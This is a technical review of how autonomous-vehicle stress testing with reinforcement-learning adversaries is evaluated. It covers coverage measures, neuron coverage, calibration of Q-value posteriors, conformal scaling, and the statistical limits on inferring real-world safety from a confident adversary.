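Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, measure test coverage by projecting test scenarios onto a plane. Their method groups similar features of the scenarios, then uses machine learning to choose the set, with one feature from each group, that best predicts whether a scenario ends in failure. It then looks for a projection in which these features and the outcome change steadily from one side of the plane to the other. The area the scenarios occupy measures the breadth of the test, and the area where most scenarios fail measures the variety of the failures, so a scenario similar to earlier ones adds almost nothing to either.

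In tests of autonomous vehicles, these areas correlated strongly with the number of bugs found, while the other diversity measures correlated weakly, inconsistently or not at all. An engineer could colour the same plane by posterior width and look for patches where the posterior is narrow but there are no scenarios.

Two dimensions are easy to inspect, but scenarios that differ in a dozen ways can map to the same point, and a gap in the full space can be hidden on the plane. The method also needs examples of failures to choose its features. An adversary that has found no collision provides none, and that is when the engineer needs to know whether the test was broad enough. Miss distance might serve as a substitute outcome, but the features that predict near misses may not be the ones that matter for collisions.

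### Neuron coverage

Other measures use the internal activity of the system under test. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test runs. Ten random inputs were enough to run all the code, so code coverage is useless for measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The same inputs never activated more than 34 per cent of the neurons, so neuron coverage looked like a more demanding standard.

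Later evidence counted against neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100 per cent, and notes that unusual failures still remain to be found. This is unsurprising, because if each neuron responds to half of all inputs, the chance that 25 independent inputs all miss a given neuron is about one in 33 million, while a hundred neurons have $2^{100}$ possible patterns of activity. Finer versions divide each neuron's range of activity into sections and count the sections reached. But *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title, and Neelofar and Aleti cite several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and fault detection. He et al. describe a study of deep Q-networks on Mountain Car in which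 high neuron coverage did not go with high reward, and an agent could reach maximum coverage simply by exploring too much.

A more basic problem with using neuron coverage to check an adversary's confidence is that it requires access to the network of the system under test. A black-box test rules out that access, and the driving model in the crosswalk scene has no neurons. An engineer could apply the measure to the adversary's own Q-network instead, but under feature collapse, tested and untested states activate the same neurons, so the measure would miss the states where the adversary's confidence is unjustified.

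## How well calibrated the confidence estimates are

A narrow posterior is a good reason to stop testing only if the Q-value estimate is calibrated, meaning about as accurate as the posterior's width implies. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov et al., 2019) gives the usual definition for forecasts, which is that if a model assigns many events a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent of them should happen.

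Calibration is different from sharpness, which is how narrow the forecasts are. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. An adversary's estimates could be similarly uninformative if it gave every Q-value in the crosswalk scene the same wide interval. An engineer needs both calibration and sharpness, because the confidence estimates have to distinguish tested regions from untested ones.

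### Hit rates, correlations and rankings

Suppose an engineer knows the true value of an action in each of $N$ states. The most direct check is the interval hit rate, the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the stated interval. For a normal posterior with mean $\hat Q_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the mean, so the hit rate is

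$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big\{\,|Q_i-\hat Q_i|\le 1.645\,\sigma_i\,\big\},$$

and it should come to about 0.9. With 100 independent cases the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a small test can't tell 90 per cent from 86. A reliability curve repeats the check at many levels. For each probability $p$, the engineer counts how many true values fall below the point that the posterior puts at $p$, and plots that share against $p$. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line, and Malik and colleagues add up the squared gaps from that line to get a single calibration loss.

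A second measure is the correlation between the stated standard deviation and the size of the error. The correlation is high if the estimator's stated uncertainty is highest where its errors are largest.

The third is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which was the ranking score in the regression experiments with clustered data. In its simplest form, it can be calculated without true values. The engineer labels some states familiar and others unfamiliar, and the score is how often a random unfamiliar state has a higher stated uncertainty than a random familiar one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

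An estimator can do perfectly on the last two measures and fail the first completely. The numbers here are invented:

| State | Size of the error | Standard deviation, estimator A | Standard deviation, estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Familiar | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Familiar | 3 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar | 6 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar | 8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 1.0 | 5 |

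Estimator A has a correlation of 1 and an AUROC of 1, but none of its 90 per cent intervals contains the true value, because every error is ten standard deviations. Estimator B has an AUROC of 0.5 because its intervals have the same width for every state. Five of its six intervals contain the true value, which is as close to 90 per cent as six cases allow.

Like the ReLU prior in those regression experiments, estimator A would be a good guide to where the adversary should go next, but not to when it can stop. All six of A's states would pass the earlier threshold of 2.3, which was meant to keep the estimated probability of a collision within a factor of ten of the true value. But in the last state the Q-value is off by 10, so the probability is off by a factor of about 22,000.

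### Finding true values to compare with

These checks require the true values, which the simulator can supply for a fixed policy. The engineer starts a run in the chosen state, has the adversary take the chosen action and then follow its policy to the end, and adds up the discounted rewards. One run is enough if the simulator and the policy are both deterministic. Otherwise, the engineer has to average several runs and account for the error in that average when calculating the hit rate. For example, if single returns have a standard deviation of 8, the mean of 16 independent runs has a standard error of 2.

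A safety claim depends most on the value under the best possible adversary, because that value determines how likely the worst collision is. Running the adversary's learned policy cannot establish this value, and trying every possible sequence of actions is infeasible. If each of the pedestrian's six numbers could take just five settings, a 50-step run would have about $10^{210}$ possible sequences. The value can be computed exactly only in small problems such as Deep Sea or a gridworld, where a program can work backwards through every state.

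Larger scenes still allow a partial check, because in a deterministic simulator the return of any run from a state is a lower bound on the best value there. If the adversary values a starting position at −40, give or take 1, and tree search then finds a collision from that position with a return of −15, the confident estimate was wrong. This check catches only some missed failures, since an estimate may still be wrong when the search finds nothing better.

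Published hit rates for posteriors connected with Q-values are rare. The clearest come from inverse reinforcement learning, where a program watches an expert act and infers what the expert is rewarded for. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) generated 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, so they knew the true reward on every square. Each method received five demonstrations of five steps and produced a 90 per cent interval for each reward.

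| Method | Share of 90% intervals containing the true reward |
|---|---|
| ValueWalk (slow sampling from the exact posterior, used as the reference) | 88.8% |
| QVIRL (their method, with a distribution over Q-values) | 90.1% |
| AVRIL (an earlier method, with a single Q-function) | 52.1% |

AVRIL's intervals missed almost half the rewards, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned one of its settings to match the reference as closely as possible. They attribute this to AVRIL tying the rewards to a single Q-function, which removes the uncertainty about which policy is best. QVIRL did well because the conditions were favourable, with a small table, known dynamics and normally distributed rewards, which suit its normal approximation. The intervals also describe uncertainty about rewards, whereas an adversary in stress testing already knows the reward for each ordinary step and is uncertain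 about what happens later in the run.

There is very little direct evidence on calibration in deep agents, so most of the evidence below is indirect. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) audits distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole spread of returns for each action. It reports no known earlier work that checks whether a trained agent's risk estimates are correct in each individual state.

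### A benchmark from 2022

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) proposed an early set of four requirements for confidence estimates. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains for longer in one environment, and it should be higher in an environment very different from that one. An agent that chooses actions by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should also learn from fewer samples, and cope better with altered environments, than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.

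The first requirement is close to the premise of Sidrane's proposal, since confidence can indicate how much testing has been done only if it rises with testing. Charpentier and colleagues added four estimators to deep Q-learning and trained the agents on three standard control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander), with five random seeds. The estimators were dropout, ensembles, deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features, and PostNet, which estimates how densely the training data occupy the feature space and treats that density as a number of observations. To test the estimators on unfamiliar states, they replaced the agent's input with pure noise.

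| Estimator | Does epistemic uncertainty fall during training? | Detection of pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No | Poor |
| Ensemble | No | Poor |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Very good |
| PostNet | Yes | Very good |

The ensemble's failure seems to count against SUNRISE, which relies on the same kind of disagreement between networks, though part of the failure may only reflect the growing scale of the Q-values. In CartPole the agent earns a reward for every step it keeps the pole up, so its Q-values grow as it improves. The five networks' estimates can then differ more in absolute terms while differing less relative to their size. The ensembles also had no prior functions to keep uncertainty high in unfamiliar states.

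The benchmark checks only whether uncertainty changes in the expected direction. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each estimator's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, which removes the information needed to judge whether its size was right, and they did not compare it with errors in the Q-values. Pure noise is also a much easier case than an ordinary crossing with one new feature, such as a parked van.

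### A frozen policy on the cart-pole

Four years later, Diaz-Bone and colleagues did compare uncertainty with value error. They took a partly trained policy for the cart-pole swing-up, froze it, and trained only the value networks for two million steps. They tested the ordinary temporal-difference loss and the split loss from DEVOTE separately, across five length scales of the prior and three random seeds.

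The 120 test points came from six configurations of the cart and pole, each at 20 different speeds of rotation. The configurations ranged from balanced upright to pinned at the end of the rail with the pole hanging down. The average of 16 simulated runs of the frozen policy served as the true value at each point. Based on 30,000 states the policy had visited, the third of the test points in the most densely visited areas counted as familiar, and the third in the sparsest areas counted as unfamiliar.

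The split loss had better AUROC and better correlation with error across the length scales tested. Its estimate of the starting state's value was also closer to the simulated value. On the Cheetah robot, the split loss was better on both AUROC and correlation only at length scales of 2.5 and above.

This is good evidence that the split loss ranks states better, although leaving out the middle third of the points makes familiar and unfamiliar states easier to tell apart. It is little help in judging whether the confidence bands were the right width. Diaz-Bone and colleagues plot one-standard-deviation bands and warn that these are not calibrated intervals. In parts of the rarely visited regions, the value predictions were poor with both losses. For a calibrated normal posterior, about 68 per cent of the true values should fall inside such a band. The paper doesn't report how many did, though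 its 120 points would have been enough for a rough count.

Freezing the policy also removes much of the difficulty, because the values and the distribution of visited states stay fixed. Both change while an adversary is still learning. Engineers want to know the best adversary's values, which this design can't provide.

### The cold posterior effect

If a posterior is correct, making it artificially narrower should hurt. van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, tested this for deep Q-learning by raising the posterior to a power:

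$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;\big(p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the distribution is the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate it around its peaks. For a normal distribution, the variance shrinks in proportion to $T$, so $T=0.1$ leaves about a third of the original standard deviation and $T=0.01$ leaves a tenth. At $T=0$, only the peaks remain, and the sampler becomes ordinary training with weight decay.

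Their agent ran ten sampling chains in parallel and used Thompson sampling. They tried five temperatures (0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1) on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 50 seeds, and on Deep Sea grids of several sizes with 40 seeds. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on Breakout, the game on which they had tuned the agent's settings at $T=1$. Deep Sea rewards exploration, so an agent that underestimates its uncertainty should do badly there, but the ten networks at $T=0$ still did better than the full posterior. Those networks can disagree because each settles at its own peak of the posterior, but they don't capture the posterior's width around each peak.

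Researchers had already seen this cold posterior effect in image classification. It suggests a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling at $T=1$. It doesn't suggest that the posterior at $T=0$ has the right width, because that setting understates uncertainty by design. An engineer who chose the temperature by counting the collisions an adversary causes could easily end up with the most overconfident setting available.

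### Testing the prior and the likelihood

van der Vaart and colleagues looked for the fault in both assumptions. For the prior, they trained ordinary Q-networks on 18 small environments and collected the weights of one hidden layer. Extreme weights were more common than a normal distribution allows. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted much better. The difference is large far from the centre: a weight five standard deviations from zero or further has a chance of about one in 1.7 million under a normal distribution and one in 1,200 under a Laplace distribution with the same variance. A normal prior therefore all but rules out some weights that training regularly produces.

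Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior of the same width takes one line of code, and it raised the scores on MinAtar without retuning. A more flexible prior, fitted to the trained weights from environments other than MinAtar, raised them again and almost closed the gap between $T=1$ and $T=0$ in three of the four games. Neither prior made much difference at $T=0$, so the improvement seems to come from a better posterior, not just better regularisation.

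The usual likelihood, which assumes that temporal-difference errors are normally distributed, did worse. Van der Vaart and colleagues trained agents on 19 environments and compared the errors at the end of training with a normal distribution, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test rejected the normal distribution in all 19 environments, even though its mean and standard deviation were fitted to the data. It also rejected a second candidate, which the paper gives as the logistic distribution in the main text and the Laplace in the appendix.

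A failed test may reflect only a small discrepancy, because each test used 8,192 errors, enough for a gap of about one percentage point to cause a rejection. The shapes of the error distributions are more worrying, because they differed greatly between environments even after rescaling. A value of $\sigma_\epsilon$ that suits one scene therefore can't be assumed to suit another, and in a Bayesian last layer with plenty of data, the width of every interval is proportional to $\sigma_\epsilon$. The distributions also changed during training, from broad at the start to sharply peaked later.

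In the deterministic crosswalk scene, the likelihood describes only errors in the learned values, and there is no theory of how those errors should be distributed. If the likelihood has the wrong shape, the posterior can stay too narrow or centred in the wrong place, however much data the adversary collects.

### Why a stronger adversary may be no better calibrated

van der Vaart and colleagues measured scores throughout and never hit rates. One of their experiments shows how far apart the two can be. They fitted a separate likelihood to the temporal-difference errors of a fully trained agent in each of the four games, which gives a new agent knowledge it could not normally have. With this more realistic likelihood, $T=1$ did beat $T=0$ in three games, as theory predicts. But all the agents did considerably worse than with the improved prior alone, and on Asterix they learned nothing. The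 sharp peak of the realistic likelihood probably makes training unstable. It may also be why $T=0$ lost, so the reversal is weak evidence that the posterior had become correct.

Scores are uninformative about calibration because an agent's reward depends on which actions it takes, and that depends on how it ranks them. If every Q-value in the crosswalk scene were 50 too high, the trained adversary would behave exactly the same, but every interval narrower than 50 would miss the true value. Malik and colleagues concede that uncalibrated forecasts can still work well if they rank the actions correctly. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* also notes that distributional methods can help an agent even when the distributions they learn are inaccurate.

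Better calibration can raise the reward. Malik and colleagues had an agent order perishable goods for a supermarket using a forecast of demand. Recalibrating the forecast improved the total reward from −20,506 to −16,793, because the agent ran out of stock less often. But a high reward doesn't show that the estimates are calibrated, since it can also come from well-ranked but miscalibrated estimates, or from tuning the settings until the reward was high.

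### Selection by optimisation

Calibration is normally measured as an average over many cases, but an adversary chooses the action with the highest estimated value rather than a random one, and it has often overestimated that action's value.

Take the earlier example of actions that are all worth −20, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 5 in their estimates, and allow more than two actions. The engineer knows the size of the errors and gives each estimate a correct 95 per cent interval. Over all actions the hit rate is 95 per cent. For the chosen action it depends on how many there were to choose from:

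| Number of actions | Average estimate for the chosen action | Hit rate for the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | 95% |
| 2 | −17.2 | 95% |
| 10 | −12.3 | 78% |
| 100 | −7.5 | 8% |

With a hundred actions, the confidence intervals are perfectly calibrated on average, but the interval an engineer would read, the one for the action the adversary chooses, is nearly always wrong. Ensemble members that share data make similar errors, which reduces this effect. However, the adversary chooses again at every step, so the overestimation accumulates over a run.

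An exact posterior with the right prior would not have this problem. Its intervals are correct given the data, so they stay correct for any choice that depends only on the data. In the example, such a prior would give high probability to the actions all being about equally good, which would pull the highest estimate back down. This protection depends on how accurate the prior and the likelihood are, and the tests on MinAtar give little reason to trust the usual ones.

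An adversary that is still running simulations can correct some of these mistakes. If it overestimates the value of a dash across the road, it tries the dash and corrects the estimate, but underestimates last longer. Suppose that holding course is worth −2 and a late dash is actually worth −1, but the adversary values the dash at −8 with a standard deviation of 1. Even with a bonus of one standard deviation, the dash scores −7, so the adversary doesn't try it again and the error of seven standard deviations remains. van der Vaart and colleagues similarly say of exploration in general that bounds that are too loose waste samples, while bounds that are too tight can stop the agent from ever taking the best action. In adversarial testing, that action is the one more likely to cause a collision, and a hit rate calculated from the adversary's own runs would not include it.

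Malik and colleagues saw both kinds of error in a simpler problem. They tested LinUCB, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options using the same Bayesian linear regression as the last layer of a Bayesian deep Q-network. On artificial data that fitted the linear model, recalibration made no difference because the intervals were already right. On real data it helped, in one case raising the reward from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. The uncalibrated version tended to overestimate the option it chose and underestimate the best one. However, they looked only at moments when the recalibrated version chose correctly and the uncalibrated one did not, so some of this pattern comes from that selection.

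### A warning from image classification

Research on image classifiers gives a more extreme example of what happens to Bayesian confidence when an optimiser picks the inputs. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) made small changes to images to mislead Bayesian neural networks. They tested four ways of approximating the posterior, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow reference method, on up to three sets of images. Accuracy collapsed for all four methods, and on handwritten digits the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network fell from 99.3 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

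The networks might still have been useful if they had been uncertain about the altered images. To check whether they were, Feng and colleagues mixed altered and original images in equal numbers, discarded the most uncertain predictions first, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all discard rates. An ideal detector would score 87.5 per cent, random discarding would score 50 per cent, and the worst possible detector would score 12.5 per cent. Under the strongest attack on the digits, the three faster methods scored between 18 and 27 per cent, so they were more confident about the altered images than about the originals. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60 per cent on the digits and 41 per cent on pictures of clothing.

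Earlier papers had reported that Bayesian neural networks resist adversarial attacks. Feng and colleagues traced those results to errors in the attack code, which weakened the search and made the networks look safe. In one case, a reported accuracy of 97 per cent under attack fell to 2 per cent after the correction.

The analogy with stress testing is limited because these attackers could read the network's weights, and their strongest attack was designed to search for low uncertainty. The pedestrian adversary is trained to make the car fail, not to fool its own Q-network. But it chooses actions by maximising that network's output, so it can also move towards inputs where the network is wrong but confident.

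### Recalibration on held-out data

Miscalibration often has a regular pattern, so one can try to measure and correct it. Malik and colleagues do this after each round of data collection. The agent sets some of its data aside, trains its model on the rest, and then uses the held-out data to fit a function $R$ that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. If 30 per cent of the held-out outcomes fall below the model's predicted 10th percentile, then $R(0.1)=0.3$. The agent then plans with the corrected probabilities. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the corrected agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed.

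A model that predicts the next state can be corrected against the simulator, which shows what the next state really was. The simulator doesn't directly provide true Q-values for the same kind of comparison. An engineer could freeze the adversary's policy, simulate returns from held-out states, and fit the correction to those returns, but this would calibrate the estimates for that policy only. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recalibrates value estimates from a fixed data set without assuming that the network can represent the true value function. However, it adjusts the estimates themselves, while the stress-testing proposal depends on the widths of the uncertainty intervals around them.

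A correction of this kind could repair estimator A in the earlier example. Its errors are all ten standard deviations, so multiplying every interval width by about 6.1 would bring all six true values inside their intervals. The correction could not repair estimator B's ranking, because states with equal widths would still have equal widths after the same correction was applied to all of them. It also could not undo feature collapse, because a tested state and an untested one with the same features would still have the same interval.

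Malik and colleagues use a definition of calibration that assumes states, actions and outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution. A learning agent violates this assumption because it visits different states after each round. Repeating the correction limits the resulting error but can't remove it, since the held-out data always come from an earlier policy than the one they are meant to correct.

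### Conformal scaling

Conformal prediction makes a weaker assumption and gives a guarantee for a finite number of samples. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies it to an ensemble of value networks that learns from a fixed data set. The method sets aside a fifth of the transitions and computes, for each one, how badly the ensemble's average value $\bar V$ fits the step:

$$\alpha_i=\big|\,r_i+\gamma\,\bar V(s_i')-\bar V(s_i)\,\big|.$$

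It then sorts these residuals and picks a high one, $\hat q$, as a threshold. With 99 held-out transitions and a target of 90 per cent, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest. If the next transition is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the hundred is equally likely, its residual has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than $\hat q$. The errors need not be normally distributed. The method then divides the ensemble's standard deviation in each state by $\hat q$ and treats a result above 1 as a sign that the data there are too sparse.

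The guarantee applies to the residuals, but an engineer wants one for the values. A small residual shows only that neighbouring estimates are consistent with each other. If each of 50 steps has a residual of 0.1 in the same direction, the value at the start is off by 3.95, as in the earlier example of correlated errors. Dividing by $\hat q$ doesn't extend the guarantee to the ensemble's spread either. Upadhyay describes this step as a global rescaling that makes different tasks comparable but gives no guarantee for individual states. When Upadhyay left the rescaling out, the average score on four tasks fell from 59.4 to 45.2 with one random seed, but this score again measures reward rather than calibration.

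Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for a fixed data set split at random, but a poor one for an adversary that is still learning. The guarantee holds for the networks as they were when the program computed $\hat q$, and the finished policy may visit states that the held-out data do not represent. The value of $\hat q$ took about 300,000 training steps to settle. Upadhyay suggests two extensions. One gives more weight to held-out transitions that resemble the states the new policy visits, which is impossible for a region with no transitions. The other adjusts $\hat q$ continuously, raising it after each miss and lowering it slightly otherwise, to keep the long-run share of misses near the target as the states change.

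Both the original guarantee and the continuous version hold only on average, and an adversary's runs are spread very unevenly across situations. The pedestrian, for example, held course in 9,400 of 10,000 crossings. If the intervals were right for all of those and wrong for the other 600, the hit rate would be 94 per cent, above a target of 90 per cent. Setting a separate threshold for each region of the scene would expose the problem, but each region would then need its own held-out runs, including the regions where the engineer had hoped the adversary's confidence would make more runs unnecessary.

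## What a confident adversary shows about the tested system

An engineer who stops testing because the adversary is confident relies on a chain of inferences. For the crosswalk it runs as follows:

1. The posterior over the Q-values is narrow.
2. So the Q-values are nearly right.
3. So the adversarial policy is nearly the best one.
4. So no likelier failure exists in the simulator.
5. So the real car is acceptably safe.

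The width of the posterior is evidence only about whether the Q-values are right. The later inferences depend on the reward, the search and the simulator, and confidence in the Q-values can't make up for a fault in any of those. Uncertainty also accumulates, so an engineer who gave each of the four inferences a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, should be only about 66 per cent sure of the conclusion.

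### From a narrow posterior to accurate Q-values

This inference holds if the posterior is calibrated for the value under the best possible adversary in the region where the engineer wants to stop testing. The calibration evidence for deep agents is much too weak to establish this.

Suppose the car's emergency braking switches off below walking pace, and no run has slowed the car to that speed. The Q-networks extrapolate from faster runs, where the brakes worked, and may agree closely on values that are all wrong. If those values are too low, the adversary avoids those low speeds and the error remains.

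### From accurate Q-values to a nearly best policy

Small errors in the Q-values can add up to a poor policy. Suppose every Q-value is within $\epsilon$ of its true value under the best adversary. The adversary takes the action with the highest estimate. That estimate may be $\epsilon$ too high and the best action's estimate $\epsilon$ too low, so the chosen action can be worse than the best one by up to $2\epsilon$. Over $T$ decisions without discounting, the total loss is at most

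$$2\epsilon T.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 50 decisions, this comes to 10, so the collision the policy finds could be 22,000 times less likely than the most likely one. Real errors will rarely add up to this worst case, but a useful guarantee over a long run still requires very accurate Q-values. If the actions are continuous, the network that proposes them can also miss the best one, even when the Q-values are exact.

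A recent test of a commercial product shows that a successful adversary can be far from the best one. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of an autonomous truck in a simulated highway scene where a car cuts in ahead. The adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. It learned with Soft Actor-Critic, which trains Q-networks alongside a policy, and caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 evaluation runs.

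Warner and colleagues also trained a diffusion model to produce sequences of sensor errors, repeatedly retraining it on the 30 per cent of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. The diffusion model caused collisions in only 3.1 per cent of its runs, but these collisions were more varied than the adversary's and much more likely, with an average log-probability of −1,491 compared with −2,870. The adversary's collisions all followed a similar pattern. The adversary also pushed the car's apparent position to the right before impact, although only errors to the left helped to cause a crash.

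The adversary's success also depended heavily on the learning rate. In short trial runs of 300 episodes, it caused collisions 96 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.0001 or 0.0003, but only 3 per cent at 0.00005 or 0.001. The study doesn't report the adversary's Q-values or any measure of its confidence, so it doesn't directly test Sidrane's proposal. It does show that an adversary can have a near-perfect collision rate and still miss much more likely collisions.

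### From a nearly best policy to no likelier failure

Even a nearly optimal policy only maximises the reward it was given. To support a conclusion about the tested system, the reward has to rank runs by the likelihood of the failure, and the adversary has to be able to choose every starting position and disturbance that matters. For example, a policy trained only from starting positions on one side of the road isn't evidence about runs that start on the other side.

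Even when the inference holds, a second type of failure can account for most of the risk. Suppose the most likely collision results from an early dash, through one exact sequence of events with a probability of one in a million. A sensor fault can also cause a collision, through any of 10,000 sequences, each half as likely as the dash. Together, these have a probability of 0.5 per cent, 5,000 times that of the dash. The adversary's confidence that the dash is the most likely failure sequence would be justified, but an engineer who fixed only the dash would leave almost all of the risk in place. The repaired car would also be a new system under test, so the old Q-values might no longer apply.

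The reward may also omit some harms. In 300 runs with the diffusion model, Warner and colleagues counted nine collisions and another ten runs in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. An adversary rewarded only for collisions would receive no reward for those ten. A car might also avoid every pedestrian by braking so hard that it injures its passengers. The adversary could have perfect Q-values for this car and still record no failures.

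Formal safety rules have the same kind of cutoff. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the near-collision rule for aircraft in formal logic. Under that rule, two aircraft that pass 110 feet apart, one directly above the other, don't count as a failure, because the vertical limit is 100 feet.

### From the simulator to the road

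The last inference requires a simulator that behaves like the real world wherever failures occur, and a disturbance model that includes everything the real car will meet. It also requires a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which no simulator supplies. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues explicitly assume that the disturbance model is given, so they can find only failures caused by disturbances it includes.

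One way to reduce this dependence is to make the disturbances deliberately severe. Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as a safety requirement, under which the truck's sensors must make errors no larger than the simulated ones. They therefore expect the real truck to be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is a sensible design rule, but it assumes that smaller errors are never more dangerous than larger ones. A planner might brake at once when a car's apparent position jumps by several metres but carry on when it drifts by half a metre. The study does not examine the difference between simulation and reality.

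Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, show that results from one system may not carry over to another. They tested a robot arm in two photorealistic simulators that differed in visual details, using one as a less resource-intensive stand-in for the other. In some scenes the arm grasped a can in the stand-in but not in the target. In a driving task, the stand-in replayed recorded traffic, while in the target the car's decisions changed what happened next. Where failures occurred, the stand-in's results had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the predicted results for the target. An adversary could search such a stand-in perfectly and still miss most of the target's failures.

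### Three claims a tester may want to make

How much of the chain an engineer needs depends on which claim the test has to support:

| Claim | What would establish it | What the adversary's confidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One run that ends in failure and that the engineer can replay | Nothing |
| The adversary has found the likeliest failure | A proof or exhaustive search that rules out every likelier sequence | Some evidence, if the confidence is calibrated |
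| The failure probability is below a bound | Independent runs from the disturbance model, or runs with a correction for how the test chose them | Nothing directly, but it can help choose the runs |

Replaying a failure is enough to show that it exists, however badly the adversary was trained. Knowing that a failure exists may not be very useful, though. Sinha and colleagues argue that in an open setting such as city driving, showing that failures exist is trivial, and their overall frequency matters more.

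A claim about how often a system fails has to account for every region of the scene. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues do this for an underwater robot that docks itself. They divide the possible starting states into regions and use formal analysis to check whether the robot can reach an unsafe state from each region. They then weight each region's failure probability by how often the robot will start there, and add up the results.

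In a hypothetical example, 90 per cent of starting states never lead to failure, 9 per cent lead to failure 1 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent lead to failure half the time. The overall probability of failure is 0.59 per cent, and most of it comes from the rarest group of starting states. An adversary's confidence cannot replace the failure probabilities in this calculation.

### The rule of three

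The bound that random testing puts on the failure probability comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95 per cent upper bound, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system runs n times without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 3/n on its failure probability, or 0.1 per cent for 3,000 runs. Warner and colleagues ran the truck 2,000 times with random sensor errors and saw no collision, so the bound on its collision probability is about 0.15 per cent for that scene and noise model.

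The rule of three requires a lot of testing when the acceptable risk is small. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* uses the example of a car that may crash at most once in 100 million miles. Under the rule, the manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a crash to support the claim that the car meets this limit.

The rule of three can't be applied to an adversary's own runs, because they aren't independent draws from the disturbance model. Suppose the car fails whenever the pedestrian turns back, which happens in 1 per cent of crossings under the disturbance model. If the trained adversary makes the pedestrian turn back only once in a million crossings, it will almost certainly complete 3,000 runs without a failure. The rule would then give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, when the true rate is 1 per cent. In a deterministic simulator, 3,000 repeats of the same actions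 from the same start count as only one test.

The opposite mistake is to treat the failure rate under an adversary as the system's ordinary failure rate. The truck crashed in 94.6 per cent of runs against its adversary, at least 600 times the highest crash rate consistent with the random runs. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) reports a similar figure from NASA's tests of a collision-avoidance system for small drones, in which the adversary caused a near collision in 97 per cent of its runs. That figure measures how well the adversary causes near collisions, not how often drones will nearly collide in ordinary use.

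### Correcting for how the test chose its runs

Importance sampling lets testers estimate a failure probability from deliberately chosen tests. It weights each run by the probability of its conditions in normal operation divided by their probability in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of crossings begin with a hidden pedestrian, and the car hits 4 per cent of those pedestrians and nobody else. The true failure probability is 0.04 per cent, so 3,000 random runs would produce about one collision. If a tester instead hides the pedestrian in half the runs, 3,000 runs would produce about 60 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 60 × 0.02 / 3,000, which is also 0.04 per cent. This estimate is much more precise because it is based on about 60 collisions instead of one.

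In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind combined this correction with a failure-probability predictor $f(x)$, a neural network trained to estimate how likely the tested agent is to fail from starting conditions $x$. They point out that the true failure probability is the value function of an adversary that receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for each failure. The predictor therefore resembles the Q-networks in Sidrane's proposal, except that this adversary chooses only the starting conditions.

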